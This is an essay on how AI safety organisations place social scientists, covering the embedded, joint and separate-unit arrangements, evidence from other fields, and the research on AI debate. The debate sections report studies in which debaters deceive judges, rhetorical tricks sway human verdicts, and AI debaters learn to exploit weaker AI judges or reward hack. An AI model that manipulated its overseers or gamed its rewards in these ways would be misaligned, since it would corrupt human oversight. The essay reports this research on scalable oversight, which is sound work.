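# How social scientists are placed in AI safety research organisations, and which arrangements work

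## Three ways to place social scientists in a safety research organisation

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote at the AI developer OpenAI, describes the long-term goal as advanced AI systems that reliably do what people want. Most researchers in the field train machine learning models, test them, or analyse what goes on inside them. But some open questions are about humans, such as how well a person can judge a model's answer, and the paper argues that answering them takes more than a background in machine learning.

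Most social scientists in AI safety research work for one of three kinds of organisation. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Governments run institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The third kind is non-profits such as Ought, which by 2019 was studying how one proposed alignment method behaves when humans take part. University researchers often work with all three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement of what the field should study, drew its participants from universities, developers, governments and civil society.

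"Social scientist" here means anyone whose main training is in studying people, institutions or norms. This includes economists, psychologists, political scientists and governance researchers, as well as ethicists, who would not normally call themselves social scientists. (Irving and Askell's list runs from experimental psychology to political science, with law and neuroscience as neighbouring fields.) A "technical team" is a group whose main work is building, training, testing or analysing machine learning models, and "engineer" means any member of one, including those with "scientist" in their job title.

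### The three arrangements

In the **embedded arrangement**, a social scientist is a member of a technical team and shares its manager, projects and workplace. A psychologist might join the team that trains a model on human ratings and work out how to question the raters.

In the **joint arrangement**, social scientists and engineers share one team or project and choose its questions together. The psychologist might still study raters, but she would have helped decide whether to study them. Anthropic's institute for research on AI's effects employs machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, as one would expect of a joint team, but this mix of staff doesn't show who chooses the questions.

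In a **separate unit**, social scientists have their own group, head and agenda. They reach technical teams through advice, review or publication.

Other literatures use "embedded" much more loosely, which matters when reading their evidence. *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) proposes that ethicists and developers of medical AI address ethical issues together, which is closer to a joint arrangement. In health services research, the term usually describes someone who belongs to two organisations. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (Vindrola-Padros, Pape and colleagues, 2016) starts from a definition in which the researcher is on the staff of a hospital or school but keeps a university affiliation. Even the name for such posts varies. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings* (Kneale, Stansfield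 and colleagues, 2024) collected 229 evaluations of them and counted 108 different terms, with only 17 of the studies using "embedded researcher".

A social scientist can also be on a technical team's staff list and still work apart from it. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, discuss proposals for a resident "ethics engineer" and warn against mixed teams in which each side keeps to its own expertise. They want members to learn each other's languages and work jointly. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it is a fair warning against using an organisation chart to judge how people work together.

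### Five choices inside each arrangement

Each arrangement is a bundle. An organisation that sets one up has to decide who manages the social scientist, where that person sits, who pays, who picks the questions and who approves publication. The usual settings are these:

| Choice | Embedded | Joint | Separate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Head of the technical team | One head for both groups, or two co-leads | Head of the unit |
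| Workplace | With the engineers | Shared by both groups | With other social scientists |
| Money | Technical team's budget | Shared budget or project grant | Unit's own budget |
| Questions | Mostly the technical team | Both groups together | The unit |
| Publication | Technical team's normal approval | Both groups, then the organisation | Head of the unit, then often the organisation |

These settings can vary independently. The clearest evidence comes from English local government, where Dowling, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe their own five posts in *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government*. One researcher had an academic employer, but the council funded the post and its deputy director of public health was the line manager. Another also had an academic employer, but a research body funded the post and the researcher had a manager at each site. Two were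 council employees funded by a separate public body. All five, including the one whose role the study calls "fully embedded", spent at most one day a week on council premises.

These five first-person accounts show that the combinations exist, but they cannot show which works best. The five writers add that they ended up doing much the same tasks despite their different combinations.

The larger map by Kneale and colleagues points the same way on the matter of desks. It codes physical presence separately from being on the staff or part of the team's culture, and separately again from taking part in meetings and routine tasks. In one cluster of 46 studies, none had confirmed that the researcher worked on the host's premises. About 72 per cent of those studies still described the researcher as producing research, against 74 per cent in the "classic" cluster, where every researcher was physically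 present. (That is a measure of what people did. Whether anyone used the results is another matter.)

The choices could also be counted differently. Ward (2021), in *Embedding researchers in service organisations*, reports ten features that varied across 45 schemes in UK health settings, including the balance of power and how far the researcher belongs to both the research and service settings, and concludes that there is no single model. The five choices here are narrower because a manager can write them into a contract or a budget.

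Publication approval is the easiest of them to overlook. If the company's lawyers or executives can stop a paper, even a separate unit with its own head and budget can't decide whether its findings are published, though it can choose what to study. Conversely, an embedded economist could have a written right to publish that the engineers working alongside them lack.

### Common mixtures

Since the choices come apart, many real posts are mixtures.

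A separate unit can appoint a liaison, whose assigned job is to carry findings and questions to another group. Employers seem to routinely want social scientists to do this. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) analysed 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022, 14 of them for researchers in law, philosophy and the social sciences. The duties for this group included acting as liaison and translator between research, product, policy and legal teams, as well as doing research, assessing the impact of AI systems and advising on policy. Someone with all these duties may not do much liaison work. Much also depends on whether technical teams have to engage with the liaison. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of company AI ethics staff, asked participants whether anything required teams to engage them.

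Under rotation, a social scientist spends some months in a technical team and then returns to the unit. An engineer can also spend a period among social scientists. Kneale and colleagues found a similar arrangement to be quite common outside AI. Of their 229 studies, 51 fell into a "reverse" group, where practitioners or policymakers typically moved into research settings or the line between the two roles blurred.

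In another arrangement, a university employs and promotes the researcher, while the host organisation provides access and a place to work. The UK's Knowledge Transfer Partnerships put researchers into companies in roughly this way, under joint management. Kneale and colleagues contrast the partnerships' clear funding and objectives with looser schemes in which researchers must first work out their own role.

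An organisation can use several of these arrangements at once. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that went with Irving and Askell's paper, said the company was hiring full-time social scientists and meeting regularly with a behavioural science centre at Stanford University.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has sixty engineers in five teams of twelve and hires five social scientists. It could put one in each team, put all five in one team and run that team jointly, or give them a unit of their own.

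| | Engineers beside each social scientist | Other social scientists beside each | Engineers with no social scientist beside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each team | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All five in one joint team | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Separate unit | 0 | 4 | 60 |

A joint team gives its own members the benefits of both other arrangements. With five social scientists and five teams of twelve engineers, sixty pairs of one engineer and one social scientist work side by side, whether the laboratory spreads the social scientists across the teams or puts them all in one. Putting them together also creates ten pairs of social scientists who can check each other's work. But the forty-eight engineers on the other four teams don't benefit unless somebody passes on what the joint team learns.

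In a liaison scheme, each member of the separate unit might spend one day in five with a particular technical team. Every engineer would then have a social scientist to ask, and the five social scientists would still have one another as colleagues for the rest of the week. But each team would get only a fifth of the time that an embedded colleague would give it.

The table overstates how well members of a separate unit can review each other's work, because "social scientist" covers many disciplines. If the five are an economist, a political scientist, an ethicist and two psychologists, only the psychologists have a colleague who could properly referee their work.

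### What it would mean for an arrangement to work

People want different things from these posts, so "does it work?" needs splitting up. Five tests cover most of it.

*Uptake* is a change in a technical decision, model, test or product that someone can trace to social-science work. This is a demanding standard. A review of embedded researchers by the EPPI Centre, a research unit at University College London, mostly found early "upstream" changes, such as a new ethics process or a journal club, and did not observe change across whole organisations. A journal club might lead to uptake, but would not count as uptake here.

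*Research quality* is whether the work would satisfy a competent reader from the social scientist's own field and is about AI systems as they actually are. *Independence* is the social scientist's ability to choose questions and publish findings that the host organisation would prefer not to see.

*Durability* is whether the arrangement survives a reorganisation, a budget cut or the departure of the person who championed it. In the invented laboratory, one resignation from an embedded post leaves twelve engineers with no social scientist, whereas a unit of five still has four. But an executive can close a unit with a single decision. Organisations also switch between arrangements. On Think Tanks' *Does your think tank embed communications staff in research teams?* mentions one that moved its communications staff out of research teams into a central group, then put them back a few years later.

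The last test is *careers*, meaning whether the social scientist can get promoted, build a record that others in the field respect, and find a next job.

The same feature of an arrangement can help it pass one of these tests and make it fail another, as with uptake and independence. A social scientist who works with the people training a model and knows what they will decide next week is best placed to change it, but also depends on them. The difficulties that Vindrola-Padros and colleagues gathered from 17 articles include reliance on the host, which can shape both what researchers study and what they release, and the effort of keeping a critical distance from co-workers.

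Working apart from engineers can also lead to poor judgement. Schiff and colleagues note that staff who meet the engineers only occasionally may make crude decisions, such as banning a system that the engineers could have modified. Anthropic (2026) argues that good research on AI's effects needs close contact with frontier systems. This claim favours research inside companies like Anthropic, but it is hard to dismiss when outsiders cannot see the systems. An independent unit without access may learn little worth reporting, and its findings may not be used.

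Getting research used can also conflict with research quality. *Transforming mental health systems*, a paper in favour of embedded researchers, says that they should spend at least 70 per cent of their time on the host system's needs, and that they aim for fast, local answers while other researchers look for findings that generalise. In an AI company, a quick study of one model's users may meet the team's immediate needs but be of little interest a year later.

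The same split can affect researchers' careers. *Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* describes researchers whose university judges them on papers and grants while their host judges them on results, which may harm their progression. *Bugs in the Bed*, on research inside government health programmes, defends some "strategic isolation" of researchers from their hosts and says that even the scholars who promote embedded science rarely practise it. If the same holds in AI safety, an embedded post could be good for the laboratory but bad for the researcher, which would make the arrangement hard to sustain over time.

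### Has anyone compared the three directly?

A search of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onward found no study that directly compares the three arrangements in AI safety organisations. Older work or work published elsewhere could include one.

The closest studies cover other kinds of staff in other kinds of organisation. *Embedding or bridging?* (2026) studies teams that apply AI to the natural sciences. It sorts the departments and laboratories listed on their papers into science, AI and hybrid units, and reports that the teams differ more in how they recombine knowledge than in how novel their problems are. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) follows a Norwegian financial firm, with 18 interviews and ten days of observation in each of two teams. Data scientists there went from internal consultants to full team members, which made the team less dependent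 on outsiders. They moved from a separate unit to an embedded arrangement, but they were technical specialists joining other technical staff, so their backgrounds were closer to their colleagues' than an ethicist's would be.

Outside AI there are many more studies but hardly any controlled comparisons. Of the 229 evaluations that Kneale and colleagues mapped, two were randomised trials, and one was a pilot that paired social work students with their field instructors.

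## What safety research needs from social science, and what theory predicts about placement

No study compares the three arrangements directly, so we have to work out what each should be good for, which depends on the work the social scientists do. A psychologist who tests a training method needs things from the engineers that a lawyer who studies AI regulation doesn't. Irving and Askell's argument for employing social scientists in AI safety, the best-known one, is mostly about people like the psychologist.

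### Irving and Askell's argument

Irving and Askell begin with how developers teach a model what people want. Nobody can write rules detailed enough to capture human values, so developers train models to learn them. They ask people many questions about which of two answers or actions is better, train one model to predict the replies, and then train the AI system to produce what that model rates highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

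If people always answered such questions accurately, the only uncertainty left would be about the machine learning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives several reasons why they won't. People have biases. They may also lack the necessary knowledge; most people, for example, don't know enough to say whether an injury amounted to medical malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than the available time allows. Answers also depend on wording, and Irving and Askell suspect that "Do you prefer A or B?" gets worse answers than a version that first shows the person a relevant argument.

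Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes, but a mistake that most people share stays in the data, and the model learns it. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained this way may have no standard of truth other than the answers people call best, so it could unintentionally mislead people.

Whether a training method works depends partly on how people reason, and finding that out takes experiments on people. Irving and Askell didn't want to wait for better AI before starting, because the human problems might only show up in realistic conversations that the models of 2019 couldn't hold. They called for social scientists because most safety researchers had little training in running experiments on people.

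The last step is the easiest to dispute, because one could argue that engineers can learn to run experiments and might need a psychologist's advice only now and then. The best evidence against this objection is in the same paper, where Irving and Askell describe what went wrong in their own trial experiments.

### Debate, with people in place of the machines

The trials concerned a training method called debate, which Irving had proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing for them. A human judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. Suppose you ask where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. You might never have thought of the passport,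 but you can follow the exchange and judge it. The hope is that when both sides argue as well as possible, the true answer wins, because a liar faces an equally able opponent who can win by exposing the lie.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expect it to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias when someone points it out will reach better verdicts than they could alone, while a judge who likes having the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They suspect that debate works if judges are above some threshold of ability and does harm if they are below it. They admit that this is only intuition, and that nobody knows which side of the threshold people are on.

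To find out, they proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. The paper implies a division of labour for these experiments but doesn't state it explicitly.

The engineer contributes most at the start, in setting the rules for how long each turn may be, what the debaters may cite, and what happens to the verdict. A developer must later be able to train a model under the same rules, or the experiment will have tested a different method.

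The psychologist then chooses questions to which the experimenter must know the right answer and the judge must not. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. The debaters should also give no "tells", such as a tone of voice or the extra time a person needs to make up a lie, since a machine may not have them.

Experimenters can easily miss tells that give away a liar. In one prototype, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who couldn't see the picture, could check a single pixel from each. The honest player won most of the time. But the judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar can't invent them that fast. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without help from people who knew the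 experimental literature.

The psychologist would also recruit and train the debaters, who have to be good at lying because a model trained to win may be. If they lie badly, honesty might win only for that reason. Experts in a field are an awkward choice because most haven't practised lying about it. The engineer can suggest tactics that a trained model might try but a person wouldn't.

Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges, whether that ability carries over between subjects, and whether training or teamwork improves it. Their model was Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability still helped more than a year later. These are mostly questions for psychologists, but engineers have to say how many judgements a training run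 needs. Irving and Askell thought that collecting them could involve tens of thousands of people.

In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The judge had misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The researchers then changed the rules so that the judge could ask questions throughout. An observation about people had led to a change in the rules, which are the engineer's part of the work, and new rules can in turn mean finding or retraining debaters. This back-and-forth is the main reason to think that experiments of this kind need social scientists and engineers to work close together.

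### What happened when people judged real debates

The first results were discouraging. Two studies in 2022 found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then ran something close to the experiment that Irving and Askell had proposed. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, debated and judged questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This was meant to represent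 a worst case of RLHF. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The study scored each judge by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Because of the logarithm, judges score best on average when they report their real confidence. The second term penalises them for taking more rounds. A judge who stops at once with 80 per cent on the right answer scores −0.32, and one with 90 per cent scores −0.15, so the extra ten points offset the penalty for about three more rounds. Without the penalty, judges could prolong a debate until they had seen most of the story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate can make up for what they don't know.

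Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough. In the human debates, 46 per cent of wrong verdicts involved a mistake by the honest debater. In the human consultancies, 52 per cent of wrong verdicts came from the adviser obscuring the evidence. Better debaters would avoid such mistakes and better advisers would obscure more, so the researchers expected the gap between debate and consultancy to widen as debaters improved.

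Later results with AI debaters fit this reasonably well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges chose wrongly in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of consultancies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested disputed factual claims instead of stories. People were again more accurate after debate than after consultancy, judging 70.1 per cent of claims correctly after a debate.

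Carro and colleagues ran a harder test, because their judges often started with a false belief and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Comparing only the final scores gives a gap of about nine points, similar to the ten-point gap in the two studies with stories.

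The same experiments give early answers to some of the questions from 2019. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Having judges talk it over after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a fairly useful filter. Verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, against 61.3 per cent for all verdicts, but keeping only these verdicts would discard nearly three-quarters of the data.

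Irving and Askell worried most about a debater who wins by exploiting the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30 per cent of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Speaking order also affected accuracy, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

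Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may be less effective than their results suggest. They also told the models to use the tricks and did not test whether models would learn them in training. Some evidence suggests they would. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI model that was judging them.

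If AI models could do the judging, developers would need fewer experiments on people. Rahman and colleagues found that models with human-like personas reached 78.5 per cent, better than the study's human judges. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with debate, which raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5. They summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) as finding that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that training by debate, with an AI supplying the feedback, reduces reward hacking (getting high marks by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Someone would still have to check whether what an AI judge rewards matches what people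 want.

As of October 2026, nobody has shown that human judges are good enough for debate to work as intended. In experiments, people tend to judge better after a debate than after listening to one unreliable adviser. But those experiments used two-answer questions that the experimenters could mark, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check.

### How many social scientists does this argument justify?

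AI safety research may need very few social scientists. Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science, argues this in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*. Gates thinks readers take the title of the 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* too broadly, and that the job it describes is for someone with a doctorate who has run large experiments on people, programs routinely and can collaborate with machine learning researchers. Gates guesses that organisations offer between zero and two such jobs a year.

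At the time, OpenAI and Ought had been hiring for the role and DeepMind was filling a single post. One applicant to DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

Gates also passes on what may be the best reply, from a reader of the draft, which is that the number of funded posts differs from the number the field needs. One commenter, who called himself a total non-expert, guessed that AI safety could use 5,000 or more social science researchers over the next thirty years. Neither number comes from a systematic count.

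Later hiring partly supports Gates. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in shaping frontier AI. But two of the workshop's organisers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on its Alignment Team, and Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, is a research director. So the job exists, and at least these two holders have the kind of background that Gates described.

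The work has also grown beyond debate. With Irving and others, the two wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), which describes five weak points in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise to check the answers. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda covers how developers can collect human judgements in ways that reduce systematic error. This question applies to any model trained on human ratings, whether or not debate works.

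But the figure of zero to two is much too low for social scientists in general. Rismani and Moon's sample of job postings alone contains more research posts than that, though these were for responsible AI work in general. This wouldn't surprise Gates, who recommended governance and policy careers in the same post but thought that people who took them would not get to use their training. Several commenters disagreed, including one who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government and called the sociologists on those teams "massively useful".

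### Four kinds of work

Much of the disagreement goes away once the work is split up.

Irving and Askell had in mind **experiments on people inside a training method**, which test whether the people who supply the training signal can do what the method requires.

**Measuring how people use deployed systems** requires records of use, which the developer holds, and tools for analysing them without exposing private conversations. An economist might study which tasks people hand over to a model, and a psychologist might look for users who come to depend on it.

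**Deciding which values a model should follow** is a different problem from measuring what people prefer. Irving and Askell mostly set the first problem aside. They write about one person's values because that case is hard enough, and they expect people to go on disagreeing even after careful reflection. A developer still has to decide what its model says about abortion, or when it should refuse a request. Surveys can show how opinion is divided, but the developer has to choose whose opinion should count.

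**Analysing laws, markets and institutions** includes studying how competition affects safety spending, what a treaty on AI could verify, and who should be liable for harm. One of Gates's commenters had a project that involved working out how the supply of research talent affects technological progress at the leading firms, and thought an economist would do this much faster.

### Allen's account of specialists and projects

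Organisations faced the same choice long before AI. In *Organizational Structure, Information Technology, and R&D Productivity* (1986), Thomas Allen, an MIT management researcher who studied communication among engineers and scientists in research laboratories, starts from the fact that specialists need contact with colleagues in their own specialty to keep their knowledge current, and with people from other specialties on the same project to keep their work compatible with everyone else's. A department of specialists serves the first need and a project team serves the second, each usually at the expense of the other.

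Which need should take priority depends on three things. The first is interdependence, meaning how much people's work depends on frequent exchange with each other. High interdependence favours placing the specialist in the project team. The second is how fast knowledge changes in the specialist's field, since someone away from their department falls behind sooner in a fast-moving field. The third is the length of the assignment, because the specialist falls further behind the longer they are away.

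How much of a specialist's knowledge goes out of date during a project depends on how fast their field changes and how long the project lasts. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of what they know goes out of date each year, and they learn nothing new in their own field while on the project. They lose about 5 per cent after six months, which hardly matters, but 27 per cent after three years. If 30 per cent goes out of date each year, they lose 16 per cent after six months and 66 per cent after three years, which is most of the expertise they were brought in for.

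Allen was writing about technical specialists working with other technical specialists, but in AI safety the engineers' field usually changes faster than the psychologists'. Research on human judgement moves slowly enough that experiments from decades ago still guide the design of new ones. As Irving and Askell put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." AI debaters, by contrast, were impossible in 2019, no better than a consultant in 2023, and useful by 2024. A psychologist in a separate unit is therefore less likely to fall behind in psychology than to run careful experiments on a model or method that the engineers have abandoned. If Allen's reasoning extends to this case, it favours placing psychologists near the engineers even for long assignments.

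It favours the opposite for a lawyer. AI law changes quickly, and a technical team is a poor place to keep up with it.

### Three relations between disciplines

Allen's model assumes that everyone on the project wants the same thing. Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys don't assume this in *Logics of Interdisciplinarity* (2008), which draws on environmental research, collaborations between artists and scientists, and ethnography in the computer industry. They distinguish three relations between disciplines.

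In **synthesis**, disciplines combine on fairly equal terms to produce something neither had before. In **service**, one discipline fills a gap in another, which remains in charge. In **antagonism**, researchers work across disciplines because they object to how a discipline sees its problem and want to change that view.

Debate research could take any of these forms. A psychologist who recruits judges for a protocol the engineers have already fixed is providing a service. If the psychologist and engineers redesign the protocol together after seeing how judges fail, that is closer to synthesis. Antagonism would mean asking whether developers should be optimising a model against human preferences at all. The workshop proposal by Voudouris and colleagues includes suggested panel questions of this kind, such as whether one-sided optimisation is coherent and whether to move away from AI agents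 altogether.

The relations match the arrangements only loosely, with service in embedded posts, synthesis in joint teams and antagonism in separate units. A separate unit can still spend all its time answering engineers' requests. But a lone psychologist among twelve engineers, with an engineer for a manager, would find it hard to say that the team is working on the wrong problem.

Service work can still be useful, because a well-run experiment on someone else's question can stop a bad method from going ahead. But organisations may struggle to keep the people who do it. Gates, who went into psychology to understand how people work, writes that imitating AI experiments with human subjects sounded "not fun" because it wasn't about that.

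### The Columbia board's case for independence

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights too, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While the shuttle was in orbit, some engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not try to get them.

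The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle programme funded much of the safety work that was meant to check it, and the programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule and also decided when to waive technical requirements. The board's explanation didn't depend on anyone being dishonest, because people under such pressure can gradually come to accept a risk without ever deciding to.

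Its remedy was a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Setting up a separate office is not enough. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office did not control the safety staff inside the programme.

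The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. The board wanted engineers who understood shuttles to check other engineers, whereas a unit of social scientists may have nobody who can read the code. Most social scientists in AI also have no launch to approve. The board's reasoning still applies to findings that could delay a product or reflect badly on it. The person who produces such a finding shouldn't depend on the product manager for funding, or need the manager's permission to call it a problem.

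### A prediction for each task

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety staff.

| Task | Interdependence with engineers | Change in home field | Usual length | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments inside a training method | High | Slow | Months | Joint team |
| Measuring use | High at first, then moderate | Moderate | Years | Separate unit with its own engineers |
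| Deciding on values | High for testing, low for choosing | Slow | Years | Joint team, with contested choices made elsewhere |
| Laws, markets and institutions | Low | Fast | Years | Separate unit with a liaison |

For **experiments inside a training method**, Allen's reasoning rules out a distant unit as long as results and rules keep changing each other, but it gives no grounds for choosing between embedded and joint arrangements. The case for a joint team is that the most useful result may be that the method fails, and a psychologist who helped choose the question is better placed to test for that than one who joined to make the method work. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make a bad method look good, so someone outside the team should probably check the design. Once a method is in regular use and the remaining work is training and monitoring raters, an embedded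 post should be enough.

The debate studies count somewhat against this prediction. Carro and colleagues worked at universities and research institutes, used commercially available models, and did not need anyone who was training one. Basic questions about judges can evidently be studied from outside a developer. Closeness should matter more when a developer is about to train a model on the judges' verdicts, which the approach in UK AISI's research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, would eventually require. The agenda treats experiments on human input as one part of a larger safety argument, alongside mathematical theory and tests of real models. The prediction would be wrong if findings from outside researchers changed training methods as often as findings from joint teams do.

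**Measuring use** is closest to the shuttle case. A study might show that a popular feature harms some of its users, and the team that built the feature would be poorly placed to decide whether to publish. The researchers still need data and software, so they should work in a separate unit with its own engineers, a standing right to the data, and a budget that doesn't come from the product. Researchers and engineers would work together as a joint team, but the unit's head would answer to someone outside the product team. If this arrangement fails, it will probably be because the unit loses its access.

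**Deciding on values** involves two jobs that need different arrangements. Turning "be fair to both sides" into instructions and training examples takes constant exchange with engineers, because nobody can foresee the effects of the wording without testing the model. A philosopher who sends over a document and waits will have little influence on the result. Choosing between values that reasonable people dispute doesn't require such close contact, and a team with a launch date shouldn't do it alone. The arrangement predicted to work best is a joint team for drafting and testing, with the disputed choices made by people who don't report to its head. An ethicist embedded alone will probably end up in a service role, giving good advice on how to carry out decisions that others have already made.

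The case for a separate unit is clearest for **analysis of laws, markets and institutions**. All three of Allen's conditions favour one, because a study of liability law rarely depends on engineers' daily work, the law is changing quickly, and the projects are long. Independence is another reason, since the best policy for the public may be costly for the employer. The unit could also sit in a university or a non-profit. It needs only an occasional accurate answer from engineers about what models can do, which a liaison can supply. For a short, urgent job, such as working out what a new law requires of a model that is about to launch, a few weeks inside the technical team would make more sense.

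## Experiments on bringing researchers together

The predictions above assume that working close together changes what people do. This is hard to test because researchers usually choose their neighbours. Two scientists who share a corridor may write papers together because they met there, or they may have asked for neighbouring offices because they already wanted to write together. In a good test, something other than the scientists' own wishes must determine who meets whom.

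The strongest causal evidence comes from two studies, one at Harvard, where a lottery brought researchers together, and one in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move and gave researchers new neighbours. The researchers in these studies were doctors, natural scientists and mathematicians. The studies that placed social scientists in laboratories are closer to our question, but their designs are much weaker.

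### Ninety minutes in a room at Harvard

In late 2011 Harvard Medical School invited researchers to compete for grants of $50,000 to find new medical uses for advanced imaging. Such work requires knowledge of both the machines and the diseases, which one person seldom has. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues turned the competition into an experiment, which they describe in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017).

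Each application had to include at least one person who had attended one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 402 participants to one of four rooms. Every participant had a poster about their idea. For 45 minutes, half the room stood by their posters while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the names, contact details and posters of all the participants. People in different rooms could therefore look each other up, but they had not had the chance to talk at the event.

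Of about 26,600 possible pairs who came on the same evening, 52 applied for a grant together. The rate was 0.16 per cent for pairs in different rooms and 0.28 per cent for pairs in the same room, an increase of 75 per cent. This amounts to only roughly eight extra partnerships from twelve rooms of thirty to forty people, since nineteen pairs from the same room applied together and about eleven would probably have done so anyway. The estimate is also imprecise. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 112 per cent, and the effect is significant at the 5 per cent level in some of their models but only at the 10 per cent level in others.

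Whether the session helped people from distant fields depends on what counts as distant. These counts follow from the percentages that the study gives for each group:

| Kind of pair | Applied together, same room | Applied together, different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,400 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,900 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,600 (0.14%) |
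| One imaging specialist and one clinician | 9 of about 3,300 (0.27%) | 16 of about 9,800 (0.16%) |

The extra partnerships came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. For pairs in different areas, the session seems to have made no difference. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge made it easier to turn a conversation into a project, or that changing clinical area is too big a step to take after one good conversation.

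An imaging specialist and a clinician are more like an engineer and a psychologist, because one brings a technique and the other a problem. These pairs gained about as much as pairs in general, but those who had been in the same room submitted only nine joint applications, so it's hard to be sure that they gained anything. The two kinds of distance also overlap, since an imaging specialist and a clinician can both work on the brain. If the pattern holds in AI safety, a session like this would mostly help engineers and psychologists who already share a subject, such as how people judge a model's answers.

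I would not lean hard on any of these subgroups.

An earlier version of the study, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, reported larger effects for previous co-authors and for pairs that included a woman, but neither difference is significant in the published version.

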